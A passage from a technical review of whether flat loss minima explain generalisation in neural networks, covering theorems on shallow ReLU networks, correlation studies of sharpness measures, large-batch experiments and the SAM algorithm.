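With a learning rate of 0.9 and no weight decay, the largest eigenvalue hovered around 2.2. Each unit was active on at most about 10 per cent of the training inputs, but the weights stayed large and the mean squared error was about 1.105. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.1, all units remained active, the weights stayed small and the error was about 0.055. The paper labels both errors as training error, but they make sense only as error against the noise-free target, since a network that had memorised the noisy labels would have almost no training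 error.

The flat network did very badly. The target's variance over the ball is 1/12, so always predicting zero would give an error of about 0.083. The network with weight decay did only slightly better, and ordinary linear regression would have reached about 0.02. Flatness did not prevent overfitting here, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the two runs differed in both learning rate and weight decay.

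Other experiments in the paper separate the two better. Liang and colleagues varied the learning rate in networks with five inputs and adjusted the number of steps to match. At larger learning rates, more units were active on only a small part of the data, and the weights of the remaining active units grew. In another set of five-input runs, large learning rates gave even higher errors than small ones.

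They also measured how fast the error fell as the training set grew from 32 to 512 examples. With five inputs and no weight decay, it fell roughly as n^(−0.1), so halving it would take about 1,000 times the data. With weight decay, it fell faster than n^(−0.5), so four times the data would be enough to halve it. The rate without weight decay is close to the upper bound of n^(−0.096), although this range of training set sizes is too narrow to confirm a rate. The target was again linear, so the failure also occurs outside the contrived functions used for the lower bound.

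### Logistic loss

Under squared loss, stability at least prevents one-input networks from fitting noisy labels exactly. Logistic loss removes even this protection, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as predictions become confident. To prove that a network that memorises random labels can be arbitrarily flat, Qiao and Wang take n evenly spaced inputs between −1 and 1, give them any labels, and construct a network whose score on each example has the right sign and size γ. The largest eigenvalue is at most of order

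(n²γ + 1)e^(−γ)

The n² factor comes from the same sharp bends as before, but the exponential outweighs it as γ grows. For n = 100, the expression falls from 4.5 at γ = 10 to 0.0004 at γ = 20.

In Qiao and Wang's experiments, which used 80 to 400 noisy examples and 400 hidden units, gradient descent with a constant learning rate did not converge to such solutions. To explain this, they look at the examples on which the network is uncertain. If scores between −2 and 2 count as uncertain, the predicted probabilities lie between 12 and 88 per cent and p(1 − p) is at least 0.105. Low curvature then limits bending on these examples too, but the bound is about 9.5 times as loose. If the range is widened to scores between −10 and 10, the factor is about 22,000. The bound also becomes looser as the share of uncertain examples falls, and an overconfident network may have no such examples.

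The theorem therefore assumes that the network's expected loss approaches the best possible value as n grows, however slowly. Its predictions must then be uncertain in roughly the same places as the true probabilities. Between the outermost uncertain regions, excluding a margin at each end, flatness improves the rate to n^(−2/5), which is nearly optimal. This also requires that the scores are bounded and that the training loss in that interval is no higher than the true function's.

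The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which excludes the overconfident solutions before flatness is considered. Qiao and Wang show that this assumption holds if the length of the weight vector grows more slowly than n and the training loss is low enough, and their experiments support both conditions. The limit on the size of the weights rules out memorisation, and flatness then makes a network that already generalises do so faster.

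### A bias in the first layer

*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) gives an example in which a small detail of the network determines whether flat solutions generalise. As in Harwani's example, the network must output the product of the first two of d inputs, each 1 or −1. Sharpness is the trace of the Hessian under squared loss, and the network has no output bias.

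If a network with d inputs exactly fits an example whose target is 1 or −1, the squared length of its output gradient at that example is at least 2√(d + 1). Harwani's memorising and generalising networks can both reach this minimum. With ten inputs, balancing the weights of each unit lowers the trace for both from 12 to 6.6, the lowest value for any network that fits the data. Both are then among the flattest solutions, although only one generalises.

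The memorising network needs first-layer biases because they let a unit respond to a single example. Without a bias, a unit that is active on x is inactive on −x, and every unit with non-zero incoming weights is active on at least a quarter of all possible inputs, so it cannot activate only rarely. Wen and colleagues prove that, without biases, every solution with the smallest trace has an expected squared error of at most order d/n, up to logarithmic factors. Their proof shows that minimising the trace in this case also keeps the weights small. Wu and Su (2023) had already proved a similar result.

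Wen and colleagues trained networks with 30 inputs on 100 examples, using SAM with one example at a time, which favours a small trace. For comparison, they used gradient descent with weight decay. They also tried simplified versions of batch normalisation and layer normalisation. Their version of batch normalisation divides each unit's output by its root mean square over the training set, and their version of layer normalisation divides the vector of hidden activations by its length.

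| Network with one hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Does SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No first-layer bias | Yes | Yes |
| First-layer bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified batch normalisation | Yes, under a condition on the training set | Yes |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

With biases and no normalisation, SAM found a flatter solution than weight decay did, but its test performance was much worse and deteriorated further after 4,000 passes through the data. SAM also failed when softplus, a smooth function of similar shape, replaced ReLU, although the theorem does not cover that case.

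Batch normalisation raises the minimum squared output gradient when units activate rarely. Suppose one unit is active on each example, its output is the same on all the inputs that activate it, and these inputs are a share p of the training set. Dividing by the root mean square makes its output 1/√p times that of a unit that is always active. At an exact fit, the squared output gradient is then at least 2/√p. For the four units of the generalising network, p is 1/4 and the minimum is 4. For a network with one unit for each of 100 examples, p is 1/100 and the minimum is 20. In the trained network, the four largest units responded almost only to the first two inputs, as the generalising solution requires.

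Layer normalisation has no such effect. If only one unit is active, dividing its activation by the length of the activation vector gives 1, whether the unit is active on one example or on a quarter of them. Memorising solutions are therefore still among the flattest, yet SAM generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when Wen and colleagues fixed the size of the first-layer weights and biases so that SAM could not reduce the trace by increasing them. Something other than the final flatness must have led training to a solution that generalises, and Wen and colleagues do not know what it is.

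### Comparing the assumptions

These theorems use different measures of flatness and reach different kinds of conclusion:

| Result | Network | Flatness measure | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAC-Bayes | Any depth | Training error under weight noise | Prior independent of the data | Bounds the average error of noisy copies |
| Nagarajan and Kolter | Deep ReLU | Noise tolerance on each input | No unit near zero on any training input | Bounds the trained network's error, but loosely |
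| Mulayoff and colleagues | One hidden layer, one input | Largest eigenvalue | Exact fit, squared loss | Limits bending |
| Qiao and colleagues | One hidden layer, one input | Largest eigenvalue | Squared loss, training loss below the noise variance | Nearly optimal error away from the edges |
| Liang and colleagues | One hidden layer, d inputs | Largest eigenvalue | Squared loss, inputs uniform in a ball | Gap vanishes, but very slowly for large d |
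| Qiao and Wang | One hidden layer, one input | Largest eigenvalue | Logistic loss, expected loss already approaching the best | Nearly optimal rate where labels are uncertain |
| Wen and colleagues | One hidden layer, no first-layer bias | Trace | Exact fit, target is a product of two inputs | The flattest solutions have low error |

None of these theorems implies that the flatter of two trained networks will have the lower test error, so that claim needs other evidence. The results on stable minima apply to every solution whose curvature is below a limit, and Wen and colleagues compare only the flattest solutions with one another.

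The positive results for one hidden layer do not transfer easily to deep networks. Their proofs rely on each unit in the first hidden layer having a fixed, flat boundary in input space. In a deep network, a later unit receives activations that change during training, and its boundary in input space is bent. Petzka and colleagues' theorem on relative flatness does apply to a layer of a deep network, but only if the training data are representative in that layer's feature space.

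The weakness these results expose probably extends to deep networks, because rarely active units add little to the average curvature at any depth. How much harm this does depends on the data and the size of the network. Wen and colleagues' memorising networks need one hidden unit per training example, and the network that overfitted in Liang and colleagues' experiment had four per example. A network trained on millions of examples usually has far fewer units per layer than training examples, so it cannot memorise them all in this way.

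The uniform ball is also a pessimistic model of real data. Images and text have a lot of structure, and if the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional surface, a unit may be able to isolate a handful of examples in far fewer directions. Liang and colleagues note that for other distributions the weight g depends on the full geometry of the data and is harder to describe. They leave those distributions, deeper networks and adaptive training methods to future work.

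## Studies that correlate flatness with test performance

To test whether flatter networks make fewer mistakes, researchers train many networks with different settings, measure each network's flatness and generalisation gap, and check whether the two rankings agree.

These studies usually measure the correlation with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of networks in which the sharper network has the larger generalisation gap, minus the share in which it has the smaller gap. τ is 1 if the rankings by sharpness and by gap agree completely, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A τ of 0.5 means that the sharper network has the larger gap in 75 per cent of pairs. When all the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, a ranking by gap is also a ranking by test error.

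The result depends heavily on which networks are in the comparison. Here is an invented example with three training recipes and three learning rates:

| Learning rate | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | sharpness 1, test error 20% | sharpness 11, test error 15% | sharpness 21, test error 10% |
| Medium | sharpness 2, test error 21% | sharpness 12, test error 16% | sharpness 22, test error 11% |
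| Small | sharpness 3, test error 22% | sharpness 13, test error 17% | sharpness 23, test error 12% |

Within each recipe, the sharper network always has the higher error, so τ is 1, but across recipes it always has the lower error. The nine networks form 36 pairs, 9 within a recipe and 27 across recipes, so the overall τ is (9 − 27)/36 = −0.5. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. Only the within-recipe τ would help someone who has already chosen a recipe.

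### Sharpness among forty measures

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks and compared over 40 measures that might predict the gap between training and test performance. The main analysis covers 2,187 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each: batch size, dropout (switching off random units during training), learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width.

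The researchers trained each network until its cross-entropy loss reached about 0.01. With a fixed number of steps, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss alone would have predicted the gap between training and test performance. They left out data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, for a similar reason. Networks trained with augmentation often could not reach a loss of 0.01 but generalised better, so any measure that reflects training loss would have seemed to predict generalisation.

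Jiang and colleagues calculated a second coefficient, Ψ, to reduce the problem of mixed recipes. They computed τ among networks that differ in only one setting, averaged it over all values of the other settings, then averaged the results over the seven settings. In the invented example, τ is 1 when only the learning rate changes and −1 when only the recipe changes, so Ψ is 0.

The measures based on sharpness did best overall:

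| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case sharpness, perturbations scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 |
| Worst-case sharpness bound, unscaled | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Average sharpness, perturbations scaled to each weight | 0.365 | 0.315 |
| Average sharpness bound (PAC-Bayes), unscaled | 0.293 | 0.360 |
| Path norm, a measure of weight size | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Fisher-Rao norm | 0.078 | 0.154 |
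| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Bound from the product of spectral norms | −0.537 | −0.434 |

The best measure depends on how far an adversary can change the weights, relative to their size, before the training error exceeds 10 per cent. It orders 74 per cent of pairs correctly. A measure that used only each network's depth and was otherwise random would have a τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of just 0.11, so the high Ψ of the best sharpness measure is more impressive than its τ.

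Its success varied a lot between settings. Jiang and colleagues also tested a rule of thumb for each setting, such as "a larger learning rate gives a smaller gap", which needs no measurement of the trained network:

| Setting that varies | τ of the best sharpness measure | τ of the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.824 | 0.909 |
| Learning rate | 0.762 | 0.733 |
| Weight decay | 0.741 | 0.735 |
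| Batch size | 0.570 | 0.652 |
| Optimiser | 0.297 | −0.055 |
| Width | 0.269 | 0.171 |
| Dropout | 0.148 | 0.969 |

For learning rate and weight decay, sharpness predicts the generalisation gap about as well as the setting's value does. For dropout, it barely predicts the gap, and the correlations for the other three sharpness measures in the first table have the wrong sign. Still, the sharpness measure correlates positively with the gap for all seven settings, while each rule of thumb covers only one.

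The pattern was similar on SVHN. Jiang and colleagues point out that they studied only fairly small convolutional networks on two image datasets.

### Looking for the worst failure

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalisation should hold in every situation it claims to cover. The researchers therefore looked for each measure's worst result, since an average can hide settings in which a measure always fails. They varied learning rate, width, depth, training set size and dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN), and made more than 1.6 million comparisons with 24 measures.

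An environment is a comparison between two combinations of settings that differ in one respect, such as a depth of 3 versus 4. For each environment, the researchers trained ten networks with different random seeds on each side, which gave 100 pairs, and calculated how often the measure wrongly predicted which network in a pair had the higher test error. They ignored differences in test error too small to distinguish from sampling noise. This mattered most for width, where only 328 of 4,000 environments remained because changing the width hardly changed the error.

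Each of the 24 measures had at least one environment in which it was wrong on every pair. Sharpness would also fail this test in the invented table, since it is always wrong when only the recipe changes.

This standard is very strict, because a measure fails it by failing in just one of thousands of environments. A flatness measure with perturbations scaled to the weights did well when the depth changed from 3 to 4 but failed completely from 4 to 5. Almost all of its failures on depth were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. For SVHN alone, some measures were reliable in about 90 per cent of environments. On average, flatness measures still did well, as they had in the earlier study. Flatness therefore seems to be informative about the gap, but it isn't reliable for a new comparison unless the kind of environment is known.

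Andriushchenko and colleagues conclude that even sharpness measures unaffected by rescaling are poor indicators of generalisation in modern settings. They found clearly positive correlations in some restricted groups, such as ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with one combination of augmentation and mixup, a method that trains on blends of two images. The correlation disappeared when they compared all the models together. For vision transformers, it was much lower even within groups that shared the same augmentation. They add that the relation depends on the data, the type of model and whether training starts from random or pretrained weights, so a result for small networks trained from scratch may not apply to a fine-tuned transformer.

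The problem is not limited to flatness. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures for deep learning are fragile.

### Sharper minima with better accuracy

Mason-Williams and colleagues compared training recipes more carefully by starting every recipe from the same weights and using the same data order for each of ten random seeds. The recipes used weight decay, augmentation by random rotation and cropping, or, as a baseline, no regularisation, each with and without SAM. The researchers trained ResNets, VGG networks and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet.

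They measured sharpness with the Fisher-Rao norm, relative flatness and "SAM-sharpness". Despite its name, SAM-sharpness is an average measure, the mean change in loss at 100 points very close to the trained weights, divided by SAM's radius. They also measured calibration error, the typical difference between a network's confidence and its accuracy. If a network is 90 per cent confident in a group of predictions but only 70 per cent of them are right, that group's error is 0.2.

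For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the averages over ten seeds were as follows. Training accuracy is the sum of the reported test accuracy and gap.

| Recipe | Test accuracy | Training accuracy | Calibration error | SAM-sharpness | Fisher-Rao norm | Relative flatness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72.0% | 100% | 0.186 | 0.000014 | 0.032 | 35 |
| Baseline with SAM | 79.4% | 100% | 0.108 | 0.000058 | 0.107 | 75 |
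| Weight decay | 72.1% | 100% | 0.174 | 0.000034 | 0.065 | 60 |
| Weight decay with SAM | 80.2% | 100% | 0.096 | 0.000087 | 0.127 | 89 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 99.0% | 0.077 | 0.19 | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation with SAM | 90.8% | 97.7% | 0.014 | 0.13 | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline is the flattest network by all three measures and has the worst test accuracy. The most accurate network is the sharpest by two of the three. Weight decay alone made the network sharper and better calibrated, but the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The results for CIFAR-100 are similar.

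These differences are too large and consistent to be due to chance, but they may reflect the networks' confidence more than the shape of the function. The networks were trained with cross-entropy, whose curvature almost vanishes when predictions are very confident. In a separate run of the baseline, the training loss was 0.0001, so the network typically gave the correct label a probability of about 0.9999. Augmented networks get 1 to 2 per cent of the training examples wrong, so they cannot be as confident as the baseline on all of them. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding augmentation and stopping at a fixed loss. The improved calibration fits this explanation, since the baseline is badly overconfident.

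The results on TinyImageNet were less consistent. With a pretrained ResNet18, SAM raised test accuracy from 50.3 to 53.7 per cent and lowered the Fisher-Rao norm from 0.48 to 0.43. Augmentation raised the norm to 25.9, but test accuracy rose only to 50.8 per cent and training accuracy fell to about 71 per cent. Mason-Williams and colleagues could not calculate relative flatness for this dataset because the calculation needed more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on their graphics processor.

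They also varied SAM's radius ρ on CIFAR-10:

| Radius ρ | Test accuracy | Generalisation gap, percentage points | Fisher-Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no SAM) | 72.0% | 28.1 | 0.032 |
| 0.0025 | 73.3% | 26.7 | 0.023 |
| 0.05 | 79.4% | 20.6 | 0.107 |
| 0.25 | 83.5% | 9.8 | 8.7 |
| 0.5 | 62.9% | 1.6 | 14.8 |

At the smallest radius, the network is flatter and slightly more accurate than the baseline. At larger radii it becomes sharper, while accuracy rises and then collapses. The last row has by far the smallest gap between training and test performance, but only because the network also performs badly on the training data.

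Mason-Williams and colleagues found the same pattern as in the invented table. Flatter networks tended to have smaller gaps when trained without regularisation, but not when trained with augmentation and SAM. They also found that a particular learning rate and batch size could make all the networks flatter, so they advise against comparing sharpness between architectures or between networks with different training settings.

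### Tighter boundaries between classes

Their explanation is that sharpness reflects how precisely a function has to fit its data, whether or not it generalises. In the synthetic experiments mentioned earlier, they tested this by training small networks to separate two concentric circles with 100 points in total. Enlarging the inner circle brings the classes closer together, so the network has to fit a tighter boundary. They used ten ratios of inner to outer radius, from 0 to 0.9, with the same 100 random seeds for each.

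The Fisher-Rao norm and relative flatness both rose as the circles moved closer, although every network still generalised perfectly. So sharpness cannot be compared directly between networks that solve different problems, even when both solve them perfectly. Confidence may explain part of the rise here too. All the networks trained for 300 passes through the data, and Mason-Williams and colleagues note that tight boundaries take longer to learn, so the networks with the tightest boundaries were probably less confident when training ended.

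Networks trained instead with random labels on some of the points had to memorise those labels, and they generalised worse. They were also much sharper, by several orders of magnitude when measured by relative flatness. Within one problem, extreme sharpness may therefore still be a sign of memorisation.

A similar experiment on CIFAR-10 is harder to interpret. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks to 100 per cent training accuracy on partly or fully random labels, then measured their sharpness on the original labels. With 20 per cent random labels, the Fisher-Rao norm rose from 0.031 to 108. But these networks had learned to give the wrong answer on many of the original examples, so their loss on the original labels was high, and the Fisher-Rao norm depends directly on the slope of the loss. Relative flatness is more informative here because the output layer's Hessian under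 cross-entropy does not depend on the labels. Relative flatness rose only from 34 to 47, even when all labels were random.

Mason-Williams and colleagues acknowledge that they do not formally define the complexity they attribute to these functions, and that they did not test optimisers such as Adam. They also leave open what causes what. They conclude only that sharpness is not a universal sign of poor generalisation, and their results support this well.

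### Counting steep directions

*Flatness After All?* takes the opposite view, that flatness does predict the gap if we measure it correctly. Its soft rank counts how many directions are steep compared with the weight decay coefficient c:

soft rank = Σⱼ λⱼ / (λⱼ + c)

A direction adds about 1 to the soft rank if its curvature is far above c, however steep it is, and about 0 if its curvature is far below c. With c = 0.1, the earlier Hessian A, which has one eigenvalue of 100, has a soft rank of 1.0. Hessian B, which has a hundred eigenvalues of 2, has a soft rank of 95, so A is far flatter by this measure.

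The reason for counting directions comes from classical statistics. Consider a single direction with curvature λ, to which weight decay adds c. At the weights that would be best for new data, the slope of the training loss is not exactly zero, because the training examples are a random sample. If the slope has variance v between examples, its average over n examples has variance v/n. A slope of s moves the trained weight by s/(λ + c). This lowers the training loss by s²/(2(λ + c)) and raises the loss on new data by the same amount, so the average gap is

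v / (n(λ + c))

In a steep direction, the weight is held closer to its best value, but each example also pulls on it more strongly. If the network is calibrated and its errors are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs, v is at most λ. Summing over all directions then limits the gap in loss to the soft rank divided by n, the number of training examples. With a soft rank of 500 and 10,000 training examples, the gap is at most about 0.05.

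This result holds in the limit of many examples, and the calibration condition excludes many real networks. For an uncalibrated network, *Flatness After All?* multiplies the soft rank by the ratio of the network's squared error to its uncertainty. An overconfident network has a ratio near zero on the training data, which it fits almost perfectly, but a large ratio on new data, where it makes confident mistakes. The ratio on new data therefore cannot be estimated from the training data, and the soft rank accounts for only part of the gap.

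In the experiments, the soft rank did much better than the older measures:

| Measure, computed on the training data | τ with the generalisation gap |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant | 0.82 |
| Soft rank, with a cheaper block approximation | 0.78 |
| Soft rank, using only the diagonal | 0.68 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

All of these use the Fisher information matrix, which is close to the Hessian near a minimum and easier to compute. The networks were very small, with at most three layers, and their inputs were MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN images reduced to 7 × 7 grey pixels. The experiments varied the type of network, the training set size, the learning rate, the batch size and the weight decay.

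The comparison favours the soft rank, because its formula includes the weight decay coefficient c, which the experiments varied by a factor of ten million. Strong weight decay reduces the gap by keeping the network from fitting the data closely, and it also reduces the soft rank directly, even if the curvature does not change. The formula for the trace does not include c. The comparison also lacks a ranking by weight decay alone, which would have shown how much the curvature adds. The soft rank's τ of 0.84 is therefore good evidence that the formula as a whole predicts the gap, but weaker evidence that flatness does.

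### Volume instead of curvature

The log-determinant, which did almost as well, measures volume. It is defined as

½ Σⱼ ln(1 + λⱼ/c)

Weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior over the weights, with a width proportional to 1/√c in every direction. The training data narrow the range of plausible weights along direction j to a width proportional to 1/√(λⱼ + c). The log-determinant is therefore the log of the factor by which the data shrink the volume of plausible weights. This is close to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's bit count, but it uses an ellipsoid where they used a box.

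The formula still assumes a quadratic loss. One can measure the volume of a low-loss region directly by finding the distance r(u) from the minimum, in a direction u, at which the loss passes a chosen limit. If each line from the minimum leaves the region only once, the volume is that of a unit ball in p dimensions times the average of r(u)ᵖ over all directions. With a million weights, a region that is 1 per cent wider in every direction has about 10⁴³²¹ times the volume. Small differences in width can therefore greatly change how likely a random search is to find one minimum instead of another.

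In *Understanding Generalization Through Visualizations* (2019), Huang and colleagues used this approach to compare ordinary networks with networks deliberately trained to fit the training data but fail on new data. The low-loss regions around the minima of the poorly generalising networks were far smaller, which helps to explain why ordinary training rarely ends at such minima. But these networks were artificial, so the result does not show whether the volume of the low-loss region can predict which of two ordinary networks will generalise better.

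Sampling random directions can also badly underestimate the volume. Suppose a network has 100 weights, with curvature 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half. A random direction typically has a curvature of about 50, and a ball with the corresponding radius has only about 10⁻³⁵ of the true volume. Most of the volume lies near the flat directions, which random sampling almost never finds. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, reduce this error by sampling more often along directions that are likely to be flat, which they identify from gradient information that common optimisers already store. They too find smaller volumes around networks that overfit.

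A local volume still depends on how the weights are scaled. *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* avoids this by measuring the probability that a network with random weights computes a given function, wherever in weight space those weights are. Rescaling a trained network does not change this probability. The paper reports that switching to optimisers such as Adam can break the correlation between flatness and generalisation, while the probability of the function still predicts test performance. If this is right, local flatness predicts generalisation only when it reflects how much of weight space the function occupies.

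### Correlation and cause

Jiang and colleagues describe two possible explanations for even a strong and consistent correlation. A large learning rate might make the network flatter, and the flatness might then reduce the generalisation gap. Or the learning rate might affect flatness and the gap separately, in which case making a network flatter by other means would not reduce the gap.

They tried to separate the two with a test of conditional independence. They measured how much information the sharpness ranking still gives about the gap once the values of any one or two of the seven settings are known. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best sharpness measure scored at least 0.054 whichever settings were chosen. This was the highest score of any measure and far above the 0.0001 for random guesses, so no two settings explain the whole correlation. But they could not hold all seven fixed, because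 that would have left no differences to compare, and the other five may still act as common causes.

Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example of a quantity that predicts test error without causing it. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that uses the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. If the classes are far apart, a short vector is enough, so the vector's length helps predict test error. But the length is only an effect of how well the data separate, since multiplying the trained vector by ten changes no prediction. Rescaling a ReLU network can likewise change its ordinary sharpness without changing its predictions. Even a measure that rescaling does not change may predict test error without causing it.

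Matching the random seeds removes differences in starting weights and data order, but augmentation still changes both what the network learns and how sharp it is, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of sharpness. Even if flatness predicts test error well, the prediction has little practical value by itself, because a held-out test set estimates the error more accurately. The main reason to study flatness is to explain generalisation, which requires experiments that change flatness itself.

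## Experiments that change flatness and measure the result

Experiments that change flatness can rule out many of the confounders that might explain a correlation between flatness and test error. If two groups of networks differ only in whether training used a method that lowers sharpness, any consistent difference in test error must come from that method. Flatness may not be the cause, because the method also changes other things, such as how fast the network learns or which units are active.

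Rescaling a network's weights in a way that preserves its function changes flatness but not test error, so flatness can matter only if steering training towards flat regions leads to different functions. The most informative experiments are therefore those in which flatness and accuracy do not increase together.

### Large batches and sharp minima

Practitioners had noticed that networks trained with large batches often do worse on new data. In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) trained six networks with Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step size for each weight. They used batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, and trained until the loss stopped improving.

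To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest training loss. The box lets a weight θᵢ move by up to 0.001(|θᵢ| + 1). They divided the rise in loss by one plus the original loss and multiplied the result by 100. The averages over five runs were:

| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
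|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT (speech) | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 80.0% | 77.3% | 29 | 707 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 49.6% | 46.5% | 30 | 259 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 57.8% | 13 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98 per cent in every case, so poor fit does not explain the difference. Keskar and colleagues proposed that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes training out of sharp minima, while large-batch gradients have too little noise to do this. They also trained with small batches for up to 100 passes through the data and then switched to large ones. Switching early gave sharp solutions with poor accuracy, and switching late gave flatter, more accurate ones.

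The effect has the same direction in all six networks, but its size does not follow the change in sharpness. On MNIST, the large-batch network is about 170 times as sharp and loses 0.2 percentage points. The AlexNet-type network on CIFAR-100 is only 9 times as sharp and loses 3.1 points.

Part of the difference in sharpness may also come from the size of the weights. All six networks use batch normalisation, so, as with weight normalisation, larger weights can lower the curvature without changing the output. When weights are small, the width of the box barely depends on their size, so larger weights make the network look flatter. Keskar and colleagues did not correct for this, although they found that small-batch training ended 3 to 10 times as far from the starting weights as large-batch training, which probably made the weights larger.

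### Retuning large-batch training

Batch size also determines how many times the weights are updated in each pass through the data. On CIFAR-10, a pass through the 50,000 training images takes 196 updates with batches of 256 and only 10 with batches of 5,000. *Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) traced the accuracy gap to this difference. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) reports that Hoffer and colleagues removed the gap completely by adjusting the number of updates. Others trained on ImageNet with batches of up to 8,192 images without losing accuracy, by raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and increasing it gradually at the start of training.

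Batch noise does not seem essential either. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) cites work by Geiping and colleagues (2022) in which full-batch gradient descent with explicit regularisation performed about as well as SGD.

These results show that large batches do not inevitably generalise worse, but flatness may still help, because retuning may also have made the networks flatter. In the earlier analysis of label noise, the pressure towards a small trace was proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Raising both by the same factor leaves that pressure unchanged, and a larger learning rate also lowers the stability limit on the largest eigenvalue. We cannot tell whether flatness explains the results without knowing how sharp the retuned networks were.

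Keskar and colleagues' own attempts to rescue large-batch training are more informative, since they measured sharpness again. One attempt was data augmentation, which they used with both batch sizes:

| Network and data | Small batch, augmented | Large batch, augmented | Large-batch sharpness before | Large-batch sharpness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-10 | 83.6% | 82.5% | 707 | 232 |
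| VGG type, CIFAR-10 | 89.8% | 90.3% | 925 | 469 |
| AlexNet type, CIFAR-100 | 54.6% | 53.0% | 259 | 104 |
| VGG type, CIFAR-100 | 63.1% | 65.9% | 422 | 271 |

The large-batch VGG networks now beat the small-batch ones, although they were still far sharper. (Keskar and colleagues omit the sharpness of the augmented small-batch networks but describe it as similar to before.)

Another experiment used three Adam steps on each large batch, with a penalty for moving the weights too far. On TIMIT, this raised test accuracy from 59.5 to 61.9 per cent, but sharpness also rose, from 311 to 928. This result is hard to explain if sharpness caused the poor accuracy, but it fits the later finding about the number of updates.

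### The SAM algorithm

Keskar and colleagues considered training directly against the worst nearby loss, which means choosing the weights θ that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ)

They rejected this as too expensive, because every training step would contain a hard optimisation problem of its own. Foret and colleagues (2021) made it practical with SAM, which replaces the inner problem with a single step. To first order, a perturbation δ changes the loss by ∇L · δ, and the largest change within radius ρ comes from moving straight along the gradient. Each SAM update therefore has four steps:

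1. Compute the gradient of the loss on the current batch.
2. Move the weights uphill along this gradient by a distance of ρ.
3. Compute the gradient on the same batch at the new point.
4. Go back to the original weights and take an ordinary descent step with the second gradient.

An update needs two gradients, so it costs about twice as much as one of SGD.

The one-unit network with output wv shows how this flattens a solution. Let e be the error on its only example. The gradient of the squared loss with respect to (w, v) is e(v, w), so a small step of gradient descent changes v² − w² by −2ηe(vw − wv) = 0. The imbalance between the two weights therefore stays as it was. SAM uses the gradient at the shifted point, where the error is e′, and the imbalance changes by

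−2ηρ|e′|(v² − w²)/√(v² + w²)

Near a perfect fit, |e′| is about ρ√(v² + w²), so each step shrinks the imbalance by a fraction 2ηρ², which is 0.1 per cent for η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. Starting from w = 0.5 and v = 2, the trace of the Hessian gradually falls from 4.25 towards 2, its lowest value for this function.

All of these solutions have wv = 1 (apart from small oscillations) and make the same predictions. Some of the sharpness that SAM removes is therefore unrelated to test error.

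### Why SAM improves accuracy

SAM improves accuracy in many settings. In *Incorruptible Neural Networks*, Jacobson, Feinberg and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, and SAM with a radius of 0.2 raised test accuracy from 79.3 per cent with ordinary training to 81.2 per cent. Larger radii gave worse results than ordinary training, with accuracy of 78.3 per cent at 0.5 and 72.3 per cent at 0.8.

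SAM's gain need not come from flatness. In Mason-Williams and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding SAM to the baseline raised both accuracy and sharpness, though differences in confidence may explain the higher sharpness. In Wen, Li and Ma's experiments, networks with layer normalisation generalised almost perfectly when trained with SAM, even though some of the flattest solutions did not generalise at all. SAM also makes activations sparser, which may affect what the network learns.

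Baek and colleagues (2024), cited by Jacobson and colleagues, offer another explanation. They found that SAM makes training more robust to wrong labels and attributed this to its effect on the network's Jacobian, the matrix of its outputs' derivatives. If these derivatives are with respect to the weights, the explanation overlaps with flatness, because they are the output gradients, which also make up the first part of the Hessian. It would then differ from the flatness explanation in predicting that smaller output gradients should help most where labels are wrong.

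Jacobson and colleagues say that it is hard to derive a useful bound on test error from sharpness in the gradient's direction, and that earlier attempts do not fully explain SAM's success.

### Training with random weight noise

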